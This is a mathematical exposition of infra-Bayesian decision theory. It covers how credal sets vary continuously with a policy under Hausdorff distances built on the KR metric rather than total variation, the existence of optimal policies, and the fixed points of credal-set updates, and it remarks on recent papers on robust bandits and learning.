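In the theory of infra-Bayesian agents, a hypothesis is often a set of environments. For a policy π, let Λ(π) be the smallest credal set that contains the belief μ^π for every environment μ in the set. We assume finitely many actions and observations, and deterministic policies. An agent can still randomize if it can choose a random number generator as its action and the generator's output is part of the observation. This also allows for a generator that the environment can predict or influence.

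As we saw, two policies that prescribe the same actions for the first T steps produce beliefs at most γ^T apart in any given environment. The same bound holds for mixtures of environments, because we can mix the couplings with the same weights, and it survives taking limits. Hence

H(Λ(π),Λ(π′)) ≤ γ^T.

The credal set therefore varies continuously with the policy. This relies on the bound γ^T being the same for every environment. If each belief converged at its own rate, then with infinitely many environments the set could stay far from its limit even though every belief in it approached its own.

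The duality formula shows that if the utility U is a discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1, the worst-case values of π and π′ differ by at most γ^T. If U is only continuous, the worst-case value is still continuous in the policy, but the rate depends on U. The space of policies is compact, so some policy attains the highest worst-case value. An agent with a prior over countably many hypotheses can average their worst-case values, and some policy maximizes the average too. The result extends to utilities that depend on the policy itself, if a small change of policy changes the utility of every history only slightly.

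Without a continuous utility, an optimal policy may not exist, even in a completely known environment. Suppose an agent receives 1 − 1/(n + 1) if it first presses a button at step n, and nothing if it never does. Every policy that eventually presses the button is worse than one that waits another step, and waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is optimal.

With γ = 0.9, fixing a policy's first 44 steps determines its worst-case value to within 0.01. In principle, we could then find a nearly optimal policy by comparing finitely many beginnings. But with two possible observations per step, a policy has to specify its action at about 17.6 trillion points over those steps, so the existence theorem does not give a practical way to find the policy.

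Optimal policies also learn whenever learning is possible. A policy's regret under a hypothesis is the best worst-case value under that hypothesis minus the value the policy achieves. Suppose a family of policies, one for each discount factor, has regret that tends to zero under every hypothesis on a countable list as the discount factor tends to 1. Its average regret under any prior then tends to zero too, because finitely many hypotheses carry almost all of the prior weight. The optimal policies for that prior have no greater average regret. Their regret under a hypothesis with prior weight w is at most 1/w times the average, so it also tends to zero.

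### Why total variation would not work here

One introduction to the theory describes the Hausdorff distance between credal sets using total variation, but its proofs use the KR distance. On infinite histories, the continuity theorem needs the KR distance or another metric for weak convergence.

Under total variation, Λ is discontinuous even when the environment always returns the same observation. Suppose one policy chooses left forever, and another chooses left before step n and right from then on. Each policy produces one history with certainty, and the two histories first differ at index n. Their KR distance is γⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, but their total variation distance is 1 for every n. Each credal set has only one member, so these are also the Hausdorff distances between the credal sets.

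Total variation does not have this problem on histories of a fixed finite length, because policies that agree for long enough produce the same beliefs about those histories.

Total variation also gives the wrong meaning of "closed". The set of all finite and infinite mixtures of the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on is convex and contains its limits in total variation. But the expectation of 1 − x has no minimum over this set, because it can get as close to 0 as we like without reaching it. The weak closure adds the point mass at 1 and its mixtures with the other members, so the minimum is then 0.

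### Credal sets that an update leaves unchanged

The Hausdorff distance can also help determine whether repeated updates settle down. In *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?*, Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025) study rules that turn each credal set into another. They allow the Hausdorff distance to be built on any metric for weak convergence, so W is permitted, though their example is the Prokhorov metric. They prove that if outcomes form a compact space and the rule is continuous in the Hausdorff distance, the rule leaves at least one credal set unchanged.

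The duality formula gives a short proof of this. We can represent each credal set A by the function that assigns E_A f to each 1-Lipschitz f that vanishes at a chosen point. The largest difference between two such functions is the distance H between their credal sets. If we mix every member of A with every member of B in fixed proportions, the worst-case expectations mix in the same proportions. The credal sets therefore correspond to a compact convex set of continuous functions, so Schauder's fixed-point theorem applies.

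Caprio and colleagues use an example with two outcomes to show that a fixed point is not guaranteed without continuity. With two outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. Their rule moves the interval right by δ if its upper end is below 1 − δ, and left by δ otherwise. Since every interval moves, the rule has no fixed point.

A stronger condition guarantees that repeated updates converge to a unique credal set. Suppose the current state determines a credal set K(x) for the next state, and for some c < 1

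H(K(x),K(x′)) ≤ c·d(x,x′) for all states x and x′.

If f is 1-Lipschitz, the duality formula implies that its worst-case expectation one step later is a c-Lipschitz function of the current state. One step therefore shrinks the Hausdorff distance between any two credal sets for the current state to at most c times its previous value. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is exactly one stationary credal set, and repeated steps converge to it from any starting set. Infra-Bayesianism has a theorem of this form for complete separable state spaces with bounded distances.

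For example, suppose the probability of a wet day is between 0.2 and 0.4 after a dry day and between 0.5 and 0.7 after a wet one. The Hausdorff distance between these intervals is 0.3, so c = 0.3. If we know nothing about today's weather, the probability of a wet day lies between 0.2 and 0.7 tomorrow and between 0.26 and 0.61 the day after. The interval tends to [2/7, 4/7], or about [0.286, 0.571]. It doesn't shrink to a point, because the transition probabilities remain uncertain.

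Caprio and colleagues apply their results to a method for training neural networks that updates several priors with several likelihoods. They prove that this update is continuous if the parameters form a compact space and the likelihoods are continuous and positive. The resulting fixed point may be uninteresting, since Bayes' rule leaves every point mass unchanged. For priors with densities bounded above and away from zero, they also claim a unique fixed point and convergence at a geometric rate, provided that each likelihood lies between two positive constants. This can't be right as stated, because a constant likelihood satisfies the condition but leaves every prior unchanged, so there are many fixed points and no convergence to a single one.

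### Distances in recent work on learning

If there are finitely many outcomes, with distances between s and D, the Hausdorff distance built on W is at least s times and at most D times the one built on total variation, because the same inequalities hold between W and total variation themselves. Choosing W or total variation therefore has no effect on which credal sets are closed or which sequences converge. This covers the agents of Aryal and colleagues. Aryal and colleagues consider decisions with finitely many outcomes and represent each infradistribution by a finite list of pairs. They compute worst-case values by taking the minimum over the list, and mixing and updating require no distance.

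Other papers use continuous outcomes. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, the outcomes form a compact convex set in a finite-dimensional space. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* uses outcomes from a Euclidean ball and requires credal sets to be closed in the weak topology. In one of its special cases, the outcome is a reward between −1 and 1, and a hypothesis specifies only the mean reward for each choice. The credal set for a mean of 1 contains only the point mass at 1, and the credal set for a mean of 0.999 includes the point mass at 0.999. The Hausdorff distance between the two sets is 0.001 with W but 1 with total variation.

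The algorithm in that paper avoids distances between beliefs by working with mean outcomes. Rewards are linear in the outcome, so the mean determines the expected reward. Each hypothesis requires the mean to satisfy some linear equations, and the algorithm measures errors by Euclidean distance from the solutions. To turn a small error into a small loss of reward, the paper has to assume that the solutions do not come too close to being tangent to the ball of outcomes. Suppose the outcomes form a disk of radius 1 around the origin. If the equation requires a height of 1, the only possible mean is the top point of the disk. If it requires a height of 0.99, the possible means form a horizontal segment that reaches 0.141 to either side. A change of 0.01 in the equation moves the set of possible means by about 0.14 in Hausdorff distance. The corresponding credal sets are at least as far apart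 in H, because the distance between two beliefs' means is at most the distance between the beliefs in W.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses the Hellinger distance between beliefs instead. With finitely many outcomes, its square is half the sum of (√μ(x) − √ν(x))². It measures how easily data can distinguish the beliefs and ignores the distance between outcomes, so the point masses at 0.999 and 1 are at the maximum distance, 1. This suits the paper's purpose, because an agent that observes outcomes exactly can tell these two beliefs apart after one observation. Total variation is at most √2 times the Hellinger distance, so convergence in the Hellinger distance implies convergence in W on a bounded space.

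With finitely many outcomes, the Hellinger distance gives the same convergent sequences as W, but its values can be quite different. Two coins that land heads with probabilities 0 and 0.01 are 0.01 apart in total variation and about 0.071 apart in Hellinger distance. The choice of distance can therefore affect the numbers in a learning bound.

Appel and Kosoy also use only one side of the Hausdorff distance. If the agent's estimate is a set Ψ and a model allows a set Φ, they measure how far the farthest member of Ψ is from Φ. When Ψ is contained in Φ, this distance is zero, because the model could have produced anything that Ψ predicts, and data that agree with Ψ can't refute the model. In the urn example, the distance from A to B is 0, while the distance from B to A is about 0.185 in Hellinger distance.

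They use this distance to choose actions that either earn a high reward or help distinguish the estimate from other models. But an estimate can be close to the true model in this one-sided sense and still overstate the reward. Suppose the true model allows a machine to pay with any probability between 0.3 and 0.5. An estimate of exactly 0.5 is at distance zero from the model, but if the machine always pays with probability 0.3, the agent earns 0.2 less per play than it expects. Their regret bound therefore includes a separate term for how much the estimated rewards exceed the actual rewards.
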